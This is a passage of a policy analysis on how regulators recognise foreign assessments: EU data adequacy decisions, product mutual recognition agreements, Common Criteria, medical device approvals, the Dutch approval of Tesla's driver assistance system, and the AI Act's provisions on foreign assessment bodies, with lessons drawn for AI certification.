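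The Commission can also suspend or repeal a decision between reviews, or limit it to the transfers that are still well protected. It first asks the foreign authorities to fix the problem within a reasonable time and acts if they do not, but in urgent cases it can act at once. It can also suspend a decision if a government's lack of cooperation prevents it from checking whether the protection is still adequate. An AI authority would need this power, because a developer or a foreign institute may stop sharing test results long before anybody can prove that a model has become unsafe.

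Repealing an adequacy decision does not make past transfers unlawful, and companies can keep sending data under other parts of the GDPR, for example by signing standard contract terms that bind the recipient. The repeal is expensive but rarely stops all transfers. A company whose AI certificate lost its recognition would need a similar fallback, such as a local assessment, or its customers might no longer be able to use the system lawfully.

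WeirFoulds' *Canada's Privacy Protections Stand Strong in European Commission's First Review Since 2001* reports that in January 2024, after a review, the Commission kept all eleven adequacy decisions it had adopted under the GDPR's predecessor.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) concluded the first review of South Korea on 23 July 2026, and it was also favourable. South Korea amended its privacy act in 2023 and 2025, and some protections that once applied only to data from the EU now apply to everyone's data. South Korea will therefore revoke two of the supplementary rules and part of a third. The Commission proposes to move to a four-year review cycle. South Korea recognised the EU's data protection in return in September 2025, almost four years after the EU's decision.

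The Commission recommended that the Korean regulator randomly check whether companies follow the supplementary rules, a basic step to be recommending so long after the decision. The review found good evidence that the regulator is active, including fines on Google and Meta, but random checks would show more directly whether ordinary companies give European data the extra protection that the approval depends on.

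### The two decisions that fell

The Commission first approved transfers of personal data to the United States in 2000, under an arrangement called Safe Harbour. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, challenged Facebook's transfers of his data, and in October 2015 the Court of Justice struck down the Commission's decision in *Schrems I*. The court ruled that adequate protection must be essentially equivalent to the EU's.

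The Commission approved a replacement, the Privacy Shield, in 2016. The Court struck that down too in July 2020, in *Schrems II*. It held that US law did not limit the intelligence agencies' access to European data to what was necessary and proportionate, and that Europeans had no body to complain to that offered guarantees equivalent to a court's.

In both cases the decisive problem was what the American government could do with the data once a company had it, so honest companies lost their approval along with all the others. Recognition of AI assessments could fail in a similar way. An authority might accept a foreign institute's assessments and later learn that the institute's government can order it to withhold findings. Every assessment from that institute would then be in doubt, including those of models with no defects.

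Safe Harbour lasted 15 years and the Privacy Shield four. The Commission had reviewed and defended the Privacy Shield, so periodic reviews by the body that granted an approval protect only weakly against its own mistakes. Both approvals ended only because an individual had the right to complain and a court could overrule the Commission.

### The dispute over the current US decision

The present decision rests on President Biden's October 2022 executive order, which limits surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate. The US attorney general also set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but Wery (2025), in *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*, reports that the court upheld it in September 2025.

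Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which had not ruled by mid-November 2026, according to Duball. His case is about the independence of the review court and intelligence agencies' bulk collection of data without prior authorisation. The Court struck down the Privacy Shield on similar issues, so the Commission's win before the General Court is not strong evidence that the decision will survive the appeal.

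A newer dispute concerns the FTC. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove an FTC commissioner without cause. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by noyb, the campaign group of which Schrems is honorary chair, calls on the Commission to withdraw the US adequacy decision. It argues that the EU treaties require an independent authority to oversee data protection, so a country with essentially equivalent protection must have one too. The United States offered the FTC as that authority for commercial uses of data, and noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision.

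In July the EDPB also asked the Commission to review the decision, pointing out that it refers explicitly to the FTC's independence and to the limited grounds on which a president could dismiss a commissioner.

Officials on both sides replied at a conference in November. Alex Greenstein, who directs the framework at the US Department of Commerce, said the FTC could still enforce companies' promises and had to do so. He added that complaints pass through several other bodies before reaching the FTC. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework rather than government access, and that the Commission was still assessing the situation. Schrems had announced a new challenge but not yet filed it.

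Greenstein's reply shows that the FTC still works, but the GDPR also requires the Commission to consider whether the regulator is independent. noyb therefore seems to have the stronger argument on independence. Its headline goes too far, though, because the decision remains in force until the Commission or the Court of Justice ends it. The Court also judges the foreign system as a whole, so it might accept that the other complaint bodies make up for some of the FTC's lost independence.

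The Commission said it would act urgently on some changes in US law, for example if the United States weakened the executive order on surveillance. The decision also relied on the FTC's independence, but the loss of that independence is not among the Commission's specific grounds for suspending the decision.

### What an AI equivalent could borrow

A public list of the companies covered, as in the US framework, would help buyers check claims of approval. For AI, the list would have to give the model version and approved use as well as the company, because a company may offer both assessed and unassessed models.

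Someone also has to check whether companies that claim to be on the list are actually on it. In the year to October 2019, the US Department of Commerce found 669 false claims of participation in the Privacy Shield and referred 143 of them to the FTC. Companies will probably make similar false claims about AI approvals, particularly after an approval lapses.

Listed exclusions are also useful, especially the Japanese kind, which names a purpose. An authority could accept a foreign assessment of a medical chatbot for booking appointments but not for diagnosis. However, the Japanese rule on mixed purposes would cause trouble for general-purpose models. If one excluded use among many removed a model from the scope of recognition, almost every such model would fall outside it, since customers can always find an excluded use. The exclusion would have to apply only to a particular deployment and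 leave the rest of the recognition intact.

A four-year review cycle might suit approval of a country's assessors, but it is too long for a test result on one model. The reviews of the adequacy decisions for Japan and South Korea were late, which is a reason to give AI approvals an end date as well. The authority should also list the facts its approval depends on, such as the assessor's independence or a particular safeguard, and decide in advance what happens if one of them changes.

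The comparison with data protection has limits because essential equivalence requires a domestic standard. The Commission could compare Brazil's law with the whole GDPR. Few countries have AI rules that detailed, and without stated thresholds an authority would have trouble saying what an equivalent foreign regime must achieve.

A more basic difference is that personal data keeps its legal status when a company moves it. A patient's record sent to São Paulo is still personal data, and Brazilian law protects it whether the recipient uses it for billing or for research. The use still matters, because a hospital's billing list does more harm if an employer gets it. But the Commission also examined Brazil's rules about use, which limit processing to what a specified purpose requires and treat a person's general consent to any use as void.

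An AI model's risk changes with its use, as the refund chatbot showed, and many countries have no general law that would require anyone to assess a new use. An AI authority that copied the Brazilian formula and recognised every system subject to another country's AI law could therefore be accepting uses that nobody in either country had assessed.

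## How do product agreements limit what they recognise, and how have they treated products with AI?

In a product agreement, each side trusts the other's testers only for listed goods, whereas in an adequacy decision the European Commission approves a foreign legal system. Some product agreements also limit how deep an assessment they accept. So far, products that contain AI have mostly come under older arrangements for medical devices and vehicles. The fullest recent example is a Dutch approval of Tesla's driving software, which every other EU country has had to decide whether to accept.

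### The standard agreement

Under a mutual recognition agreement (MRA), a laboratory in one country tests goods against the other country's rules. An annex lists the sectors the agreement covers and, for each one, the laws that apply and the authorities that appoint test bodies. If a company in country A wants to sell gas boilers in country B, a laboratory appointed by an authority in A can test them, and B can object if it doubts the laboratory's competence. B's inspectors can still order an unsafe boiler off the market after the laboratory has certified it.

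The annex sets most of the limits, because a product outside its listed sectors gets no benefit from the agreement, however good the laboratory that tested it.

Such an agreement would work for AI only where B's requirements are precise enough for a foreign laboratory to apply. For example, a laboratory could test whether a warehouse robot stops within half a second of detecting a person. But if a rule told developers to reduce risks to an acceptable level, a laboratory in A would have to decide how much risk B's public should accept, and few governments would want to hand over that decision.

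### Switzerland's annex

The EU and Switzerland signed their MRA in 1999, and it took effect in 2002. Its annex refers to particular laws, so recognition depends on the two sides updating the annex when those laws change. In May 2021 a new EU regulation on medical devices replaced the directives listed in the annex. The Swiss government had just broken off talks on a wider agreement with the EU, and the EU declined to update the medical chapter without one.

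Recognition of medical devices therefore lapsed. Swiss manufacturers had to appoint a representative inside the EU and obtain certificates from notified bodies there, although their devices were no less safe than before. Switzerland went on accepting devices certified in the EU, so recognition became one-sided.

The EU and Switzerland signed an update on 2 March 2026 as part of a broad package of agreements. The annex covers twenty product sectors, according to *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), a notice from the device industry's trade association, MedTech Europe. The European Parliament must consent to the package and the Council must approve it. In Switzerland it goes to parliament and probably to a public vote, which had no date when MedTech Europe wrote in March. The old framework continues until both sides ratify.

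The update, the Council of the European Union's *Amending Protocol to the Agreement* (2026), ties its entry into force to thirteen other instruments, including agreements on air transport, the free movement of people and Switzerland's financial contribution to poorer EU regions. A Swiss vote against free movement could therefore delay the update for makers of hip implants. An AI agreement within a larger trade deal would run the same risk of lapsing for reasons unrelated to AI.

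The protocol also departs from the standard model, because each side will certify to the other's requirements only for some rules on the quantities in packaged goods. In the other sectors, certificates will show conformity with EU law, and Switzerland will keep or adopt matching provisions. Swiss officials will sit as observers in the EU's expert groups on medical devices. Two countries could easily recognise AI certificates on these terms, but only if one were willing to follow rules it has no vote on.

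Under the protocol, a test body gains recognition if the other side raises no objection within 60 days. If its own side later withdraws that recognition, the body's earlier certificates still count unless the responsible authority limits or cancels them. This default suits boilers, which change little after sale, better than AI products, which could still be changing after the body that certified them loses recognition for careless work.

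A joint committee can add chapters to the annex, so covering another sector would not require a new treaty. But the committee acts by consensus, so either side can block an addition for any reason.

### A ceiling on depth

In IT security, governments limit recognition according to how thoroughly assessors examined the product. The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. The developer writes a "security target", which identifies the product, its version and its configuration, lists the threats it should resist, and states assumptions about its surroundings, for example that only trained administrators have access to it. A licensed laboratory checks the product against this document, and a national body issues the certificate.

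The standard has seven assurance levels, which measure the effort and rigour of the evaluation. A product at level 4 is not necessarily more secure than one at level 2, because the evaluations may have tested different security claims. At level 1 the laboratory mostly checks that the product works as its documents describe, while at level 7 the developer must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design.

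About thirty countries belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. They used to accept one another's certificates up to level 4, but a 2014 revision lowered the general limit to level 2. They still accept assurance up to level 4 when the laboratory has used a collaborative protection profile, which is a set of requirements the members developed together for one type of product. If a German laboratory evaluates a router to level 5 without such a profile, the other members need only recognise the work that falls within level 2.

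A ceiling makes sense because deeper evaluation relies more on the evaluators' judgement, and two competent laboratories may judge differently. A shared profile leaves less room for disagreement by specifying the tests for that type of product. Some European countries trusted one another more and accepted much higher evaluation levels for smart cards and similar hardware, in which their laboratories had long experience.

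Members may also refuse to recognise a certificate if doing so would conflict with their own law, and the arrangement specifically mentions products that will protect classified information. A ministry can therefore buy a foreign-certified firewall for its public website but require a national evaluation of any firewall used on its secret network.

The security target is the part of this system that AI assessors could copy most easily, because it makes the version, configuration and assumptions part of the certificate. A ceiling on the depth of assessment would be harder to copy, because the lower levels of AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe rely largely on what the company reports. A foreign authority most needs the levels that could rule out deception, and these would be above the ceiling. The national security exception would also cover much of what governments most want to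 know about frontier models, including their skill at hacking and their knowledge of biological weapons.

### Medical devices and their software

Medical regulators mostly rely on one another's approvals through their own national rules, without a treaty. They usually require, much as Brazil does, that the product be the same device with the same intended purpose.

Britain still accepts medical devices that carry the EU's CE mark, and rules made in 2023 allow this until June 2030 for devices that meet the EU's current regulations. In 2024 its regulator, the MHRA, proposed a route to market for devices that Australia, Canada, the EU or the United States had approved. The proposal excluded software, including AI, that a foreign regulator had cleared on the basis of its similarity to an older product.

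This exclusion is aimed mainly at the American procedure known as 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. Most devices in the United States reach the market this way. Regulators can learn a great deal from this comparison about a new syringe, but less about an algorithm that reads chest X-rays, because the older algorithm may have had little clinical testing of its own and each new product can serve as the comparison for the next.

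Australia accepts evidence from EU notified bodies and from a list of overseas regulators that includes those of the United States, Canada and Japan. In 2021 the government moved software that diagnoses illness or recommends treatment into higher risk classes. Under the EU's older rules, manufacturers could certify much of this kind of software themselves, so some products reached Australia without an outside assessment that its regulator could rely on. Australia also requires manufacturers to show users the version and build number of medical software, which makes it possible to check whether a hospital is running the assessed version.

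Singapore has been more generous to software. Its health regulator has allowed some lower-risk medical apps onto the market immediately if a regulator on its list has approved them and no safety problems have appeared, without the years of sales abroad that it requires for other devices. Singapore limits this shortcut by risk, while Britain's proposal limits recognition by the kind of evidence behind the approval, so an authority dealing with AI could sensibly use both limits.

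The condition about intended purpose is harder to apply to software than to a syringe. In its 2023 guidance, the MHRA asks software makers to state what the product does, for which patients, who operates it and where. For example, a foreign regulator might approve a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans and moves urgent cases to the top of a radiologist's list. If the program misses a stroke, the scan waits longer, but the radiologist still reads it. If the company sells the same program to clinics that use it to send patients home, a missed case may never reach a radiologist. The foreign approval does not cover that sale, even though the code is identical.

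A machine-learning program can perform worse in the second country even when the device and its purpose are the same, because it may have learned from scans made on different machines or from patients with different illnesses. A regulator that relies on the foreign approval can ask for results from hospitals like its own, which would usually cost much less than repeating the whole review. Some regulators also approve a plan for future changes to the software, so a regulator relying on their approval has to decide whether to accept the plan as well as the product.

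All this suits AI with a narrow medical purpose, but it does little about a general chatbot whose provider disclaims medical use, because the device rules may not cover such a product, even if thousands of patients ask it about their symptoms.

### Type approval and operating conditions

Before a manufacturer can sell a new model of car in Europe, an approval authority has to examine and certify it. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries share regulations on parts and systems such as brakes, lights and steering. Each country chooses which regulations to apply. If one country approves a system under a regulation, every other country that applies that regulation must accept the approval. Unlike in a standard MRA, these countries all test against the same text.

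The United States never joined the agreement. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explains in its account of the Tesla approval that US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks the vehicles once they are in use.

Approvals of automated driving limit where and when the system may drive, and engineers call these limits its operational design domain. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane and distance without the driver watching. It originally allowed this only up to 60 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the maximum to 130 km/h. The car must detect whether the conditions are met, so the system will not start on a village street.

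This is the neatest form of purpose limit in any of these regimes because the product enforces it. A car can measure its speed and usually distinguish a motorway from a street. The developer of a chatbot can't enforce a purpose limit as reliably, because the model can't detect whether a nurse or a teenager typed a question about drug doses.

Driver assistance falls under a different rule, UN Regulation 171. These systems steer and brake, but the driver must supervise them throughout and remains responsible. RDW mentions two earlier European approvals for hands-off driving, one for BMW and one for Ford's BlueCruise, both for motorways.

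Type approval covers the vehicle, while national traffic law still governs what a driver may do. Ireland had to change its law in 2026 before people could use cars that let them take their hands off the wheel, according to TechCentral.ie's *Tesla's Christmas wish*. A country that recognised a foreign AI approval would often need to check its own law in the same way, since permission to sell a system does not by itself allow a doctor or a judge to act on it.

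### Article 39 of the vehicle regulation

A manufacturer sometimes wants to sell something that existing rules don't allow because nobody had thought of it when they were written. Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) provides for this. (Article 39 of the AI Act, on assessment bodies outside the EU, is unrelated.)

The manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority. The manufacturer must explain why the new technology conflicts with the rules, describe its effects on safety and the environment, and present test results showing that it is at least as safe as those rules require. The authority needs the Commission's authorisation to grant the approval, and the member states vote on that authorisation. While waiting, the authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own territory, and must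 send the file to the Commission and the other member states.

Other countries may accept the provisional approval on their own territory if they tell the first authority in writing. They don't have to give reasons for declining, and if they do nothing, the approval has no effect there. The certificate headings must show that the approval is provisional and limited to one territory.

The EU reverses this default for more familiar vehicles, as the consolidated text published by the European Union (2024) shows.

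| Approval | What other member states must do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary EU type approval | Accept it | It counts |
| National approval of a small series | Accept it, unless they have reasonable grounds to think the requirements are not equivalent to their own | It counts after two months |
| Provisional approval of new technology | Decide for themselves | It does not count |

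Traficom's *Type-approvals granted and recognised by Finland* lists the foreign small-series approvals that Finland has recognised and refused, which shows that a country can refuse even under the stronger default. A country that doubts a small-series approval has to find a reason and act within two months, whereas with new technology the manufacturer or the first authority has to persuade each country in turn. For AI assessments the second arrangement is much safer, at least until authorities have some record of whose work is reliable.

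If the Commission authorises the approval, it can attach restrictions, such as a maximum number of vehicles, and the approval must last at least 36 months. The Commission must then start adapting the rules, which for a UN regulation means proposing that the UN amend it. The Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), expects that adaptation to take about two years, after which any manufacturer could use the technology. Because an exemption for one company can become the general rule, other countries have good reason to examine the first case closely.

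If the Commission refuses, the authority that granted the provisional approval must revoke it six months after the decision. Cars built before then can still go on sale in the countries that accepted the approval. That exception was clearly written for hardware, and it is unclear whether it would let owners keep using a driving feature that the manufacturer can switch off remotely.

### What the Dutch authority decided

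On 10 April 2026, RDW granted provisional approval to the driver assistance system that Tesla then called Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The system steers, brakes, changes lanes and crosses junctions along a chosen route. The driver may let go of the wheel but must be ready to take it back at once, and sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road. If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the system temporarily locks itself.

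RDW emphasised that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible. It also said that the approval does not apply to the American version of the software, which has different functions. An authority in another country relying on the Dutch assessment would therefore learn little about a Tesla imported from Texas, even if it looked identical to the car RDW assessed.

Traficom lists several ways the approval departs from existing rules. It allows hands-free driving outside motorways and a speed control that can follow other traffic when the speed limit is uncertain. It also required exemptions because the law is written for separate functions working in parallel, whereas Tesla's software operates as a single system. This last difference will matter beyond cars, because many safety rules require testing each function of a product, and a single learned system may not divide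 into separately testable functions.

RDW says it examined the system for more than 18 months. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published after a parliamentary debate in June, describes more than 1,000 test runs of its own, over 3,000 hours on test tracks and public roads, in city traffic and extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million kilometres that Tesla's test cars had driven in Europe with the system to data from recent Teslas without it. Its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics.

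Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given RDW self-published safety figures that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister declined to pause or reopen the approval, according to *Minister won't review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns* (Gore-Langton, 2026). RDW's account suggests that its conclusion did not depend on those figures, but outsiders can't confirm this because RDW treats much of what manufacturers submit as commercially sensitive.

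When RDW issued the approval, it said the system was safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it said the system was at least as safe. Article 39 requires only the weaker claim, so the approval doesn't depend on the stronger one. However, a foreign minister who quoted the first statement would be claiming more than RDW later did.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with the system, "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. This is reassuring about frequent, obvious failures, but it isn't much evidence about deaths. Dutch roads have only a few deaths per billion kilometres driven, so 24 million kilometres would normally produce none, with or without the software. RDW changed Tesla's reporting requirement from yearly to monthly, which is a sensible response to this kind of evidence.

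The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, objected to both the substance of the approval and the process. In a letter to RDW, published as *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), it argued that the system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to UN Regulation 171. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complained that a closed committee might allow hands-off driving in cities and on rural roads across Europe based on one national approval.

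The second complaint describes how EU vehicle approval usually works, since one authority's approval of an ordinary car is valid throughout the EU. The complaint is stronger for new technology, which has no agreed test that every authority would have applied in the same way.

### Who followed, and on what terms

By 20 November 2026, eleven other countries had allowed the system. UA.News' *Italy preliminarily approves Tesla driver assistance system* lists Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Italy, which was the latest and by far the largest.

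Finland took seven months to decide, although only about 6,500 cars there could use the system. Traficom did not dispute the safety benefits, and noted that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, but it concentrated on what might be different in Finland. A driver with their hands off the wheel needs an extra step to take control, which could matter on ice at high speed. The software also overtakes on Finnish main roads, where bends and hills hide oncoming traffic, even though Tesla warns in its manual that it doesn't work optimally on sharply curving roads.

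The agency's reasoning follows from the safety argument behind the approval, which relies mainly on the driver's active supervision to control the system's risks. That argument holds in Finland only if Finnish drivers can really supervise the system on Finnish roads, and no amount of driving in the Netherlands could show whether they can. The same question about local supervision applies to the hospital clerks who might be too busy to read an AI system's letters.

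Traficom also questioned the speed offset, a setting that let drivers tell the car to exceed the detected speed limit by up to 50%. Tesla defended it, saying that the system sometimes misreads limits and that a car strictly obeying them can disrupt faster traffic. Traficom replied that speeding is very common in Finland, so drivers would probably use the setting for speeding too. Sweden's transport administration wanted the EU to refuse approval unless Tesla removed the ability to exceed the limit.

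Germany obtained a compromise without recognising the approval itself. In October its transport minister announced that Tesla would cap the offset at 10%. Tesla also changed the system's name in Europe from Full Self-Driving, which the ministry had called misleading, to Tesla Assisted Driving. Tesla Mag's *De +50 % à +10 %* (2026) reports that RDW approved these changes on 3 November and that the offset now returns to zero whenever the driver starts the car.

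RDW classed the changes as minor. It kept the approval in force for the same use and informed the nine countries that had accepted it by then. EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026) reports that Finland recognised the approval a week later, on 10 November. On 16 November RDW also approved stricter monitoring of drivers, who must now keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h.

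The countries that accepted the Dutch approval early therefore accepted a car that could go 50% over the speed limit, and later got a safer one because Germany and others had held out. Early recognition gave their drivers the system sooner, but these countries gave up their easiest way to get it changed. A small country may reasonably do this if it expects larger ones to bargain for everyone, but no authority would bargain if they all relied on others to do it.

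The approval is also limited to cars with Tesla's latest generation of hardware, and Traficom noted that the manufacturer had not started a similar procedure for older ones. Italy's permit is provisional and runs to 10 April 2029, 36 months after the Dutch decision. According to unwire.hk's *意大利成歐盟第 12 國放行 Tesla 輔助駕駛 德法西仍未批* (2026), the Italian ministry told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. If that report is accurate, Italy has accepted the Dutch assessment of the software but set a stricter requirement for drivers.

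### The vote on 15 December

Authorisation for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The committee discussed the Dutch request several times during the year without voting. Mannes reports in *EU may vote on authorising Tesla assisted-driving system at Dec 15 meeting* that the committee's draft agenda for 15 December lists the request "with possible vote".

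France had been one of the main sceptics. It ran its own road tests from September, and on 4 December its transport minister said France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France also asked Tesla to monitor the system more closely on French roads.

The twelve countries that already allow the system have only about 29% of the EU's population. Adding Germany, which has promised its support, and France would bring the total to fourteen countries and roughly 62% of the population, still short of both the country and population thresholds. National recognition by many small countries has therefore had much less effect on the outcome than the number of approvals suggests.

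Denmark's road authority has said that after a refusal, the Dutch approval would lapse in six months and every national approval based on it would also end. Countries that accepted the Dutch decision could therefore lose an approval that their own officials still consider sound, because of a decision by other governments. An authority that recognises an AI assessment should find out beforehand who else can withdraw it.

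The Article 39 procedure suits new AI products well. One authority does the detailed work and shares its file, the others remain free to decline, and the approval ends if they collectively decide against it. It worked acceptably here partly because driving is a single activity, and regulators already had a safety standard for it and plenty of cars without the system for comparison. Regulators have no such standard or basis for comparison for a general-purpose model. RDW can also assess a change to Tesla's software before drivers receive it, as it did with the speed offset, but in most countries the provider of an online chatbot can change the model without telling the regulator beforehand, or at all.

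## Could the EU accept an AI certificate issued abroad?

The EU AI Act sets the requirements for most AI products that could seriously harm people, though cars have their own approval law. The Act has an article on assessment bodies outside the Union, but nobody can use it until the EU signs an agreement covering AI certificates. Such an agreement would have a limited effect, because many of the systems that the Act treats as high-risk don't need a certificate.

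### What Article 39 allows

Under *Article 39*, in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act, an assessment body established under the law of a non-EU country may do the work of a notified body on two conditions. The Union must have an agreement with that country, and the body must either meet the requirements of Article 31 or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

Article 31 sets the conditions for notified bodies inside the EU. They must be independent of the company whose system they assess and of its competitors, protect the company's secrets, carry liability insurance, and have enough staff who understand the kind of AI they assess. They must also be established under the law of a member state. A body in Toronto can't meet that last condition, so it would have to ensure equivalent compliance instead.

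Canada has an agreement with the EU on testing certain goods, such as radios, but it would probably not be enough, because *Recital 127*, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, ties the required agreement to the recognition of assessment results. Under the recital, the Commission should also pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. The recital cites the EU's World Trade Organization commitments on technical barriers to trade, which encourage countries to accept each other's test results but don't oblige the EU to sign an agreement.

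If Canada had such an agreement, a body in Toronto could assess a face-recognition system for a football stadium. It would apply the EU's requirements, as under an ordinary mutual recognition agreement, and its certificate would have the same effect in the EU as one issued in Munich.

Article 39 therefore does not cover much of what people call foreign AI safety assessments. It gives no effect to a foreign regulator's approval, a government institute's test results, a developer's system card, or a certificate that a system meets Canadian or Californian rules, even if those rules are stricter. A company can put these documents in its file, and a notified body may find them useful, but the notified body still has to reach its own conclusion.

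### Which systems need a certificate

The Act divides AI partly by use and partly by the product that contains it.

| Kind of AI | Who assesses it | What a foreign body could certify | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied European standards; otherwise a notified body | Systems for customers other than police, immigration and asylum authorities and EU institutions | 2 December 2027 |
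| Other listed uses, such as hiring, exam marking and credit scoring | The provider | Nothing | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | Whoever the product's own law requires | Products that need a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars and aircraft | Authorities acting under vehicle and aviation law | Nothing under the AI Act | Dates set by those laws |
| General-purpose models | Nobody, as there is no conformity assessment | Nothing | 2 August 2025 |

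The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reprints the law's text.

For seven of the eight categories of listed uses, the provider checks its own system, writes the technical documentation and signs a declaration that the system conforms. A company in Toronto can do this for a CV-screening tool if it has a representative in the EU. The EU therefore already accepts foreign developers' own assessments without any agreement, as long as they assess their systems against EU rules. The safeguard is that inspectors can demand the documents and order a system off the market.

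Biometric systems are the exception among the listed uses. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system and it needs an outside assessment, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place, so no private assessor in the EU or abroad could certify it.

The Digital Omnibus narrowed the rules for AI in products. The manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and that assessment includes the AI requirements. A manufacturer doesn't have to use an outside assessor just because its product includes a high-risk AI safety component. If the product law lets manufacturers that apply European standards assess their own products, they may still do so, provided the standards they apply also cover the AI requirements.

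Some products need an outside assessment solely because of risks such as radio interference. Under another amendment, that assessment no longer makes the AI inside them high-risk. Radio equipment and electromagnetic compatibility are the areas in which the EU and Canada already recognise each other's testers, so the amendment makes that recognition less useful as a starting point for AI.

Frontier models don't go through conformity assessment. The Commission's AI Office supervises their developers directly, partly through a voluntary code of practice, so there is no EU certificate for a foreign body to issue. According to BetaKit's *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*, Canada's government has suggested an international "technology stability board" for such models, similar to the Financial Stability Board. That would be a separate route from Article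 39.

When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the AI Office is responsible for the assessment and must delegate the work to notified bodies designated under the Act. It is unclear whether a foreign body authorised under Article 39 would count as designated for this purpose, so any agreement would need to settle the point.

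The EU is still building up its own assessors. Notified bodies that already work under product laws have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act. In the meantime, they may assess AI in those products if their independence and competence have already been checked. A foreign government that sought recognition now would be asking the EU to judge its assessors equivalent to European ones that have little or no record of certifying AI under the Act.

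Whether detailed European standards exist matters just as much. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and an acceptable level of remaining risk. Without detailed standards, a Canadian assessor would have to decide what those words mean for people in Europe, and the EU would have good reason to hesitate. Standards would make foreign certificates easier to recognise, because assessors could apply the EU's requirements much more consistently. But companies that followed the standards for biometric systems such as face recognition could then assess themselves and would no longer need a certificate.

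EU medical device law requires a notified body to assess most diagnostic software, whether or not standards exist, so an agreement on AI certificates would probably be most useful if it covered devices too. But the EU let its recognition of Swiss device certificates lapse, so technical competence alone may not be enough to secure such an agreement.

### The talks with Canada

The EU's most concrete prospect for recognising foreign AI certificates is with Canada. At a summit in June 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of "working towards mutual recognition of certifications for AI products", in remarks collected by 1848, a Dutch political monitoring service. The two sides already had a legal instrument they could use, a protocol to their trade agreement, CETA, that works like a mutual recognition agreement (MRA) for listed categories of goods.

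Adding a category to that list is slow. Global Affairs Canada's report on the October 2025 talks, *7th meeting of the Committee on Trade in Goods* (2026), records that Canada first asked in April 2023 to add pressure equipment, gas appliances and protective equipment, and that the two sides were still discussing the request. The EU complained that European businesses could not easily find out what Canada requires, especially in its provinces, and wanted one federal contact point for European assessors. It would discuss widening the protocol only after Canada had dealt with these concerns. Canada suggested that a new category such as AI could increase interest in the protocol.

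On 8 December 2025, Canada and the EU went further in the Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025), where they planned to launch "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of conformity assessments for AI-enabled and cybersecurity products. They intended to follow the AI Act's procedure and consider using the CETA protocol. This wording implies that Canadian bodies would certify products to EU requirements, and it gives Canadian AI rules no effect in Europe.

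The talks were also unequal from the start. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act had lapsed in parliament in January 2025, so European bodies had no general Canadian AI requirements to certify against. Canada would gain easier access to the European market, while the EU would gain mainly a precedent and goodwill.

A memorandum on AI that accompanied the statement provides for exchanging information on standards and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test systems under supervision. The Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025) links future mutual recognition to a separate memorandum on digital credentials.

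Recognition may come sooner for cybersecurity than for AI. The December statement promised workshops on each side's legal framework, procedures and accreditation for connected products, but set out no comparable programme for AI. Progress on cybersecurity could affect AI indirectly, because under the Digital Omnibus a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. If the EU recognised a Canadian body's work under the Cyber Resilience Act, that work could help a company meet those requirements, but it would not show that the system was accurate or fair.

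In March 2026, ministers meeting under CETA mentioned opportunities for closer cooperation under the protocol but did not name AI, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Driving shared prosperity* (2026). They also began negotiating a digital trade agreement.

Canadian and EU leaders took up AI certificates again at the Montréal summit in October, where they launched an alliance to create a common "prosperity and economic security space", according to the European Council's *Canada and the European Union Building Together an Alliance for the Future* (2026). Calea Europeană's *UE și Canada au lansat "Alianța pentru Viitor"* reports that the work on mutual recognition is to cover conformity assessments for AI systems, digital identity and cybersecurity. The leaders have thus repeated a year-old political commitment, but Canada still has no agreement that would satisfy Article 39.

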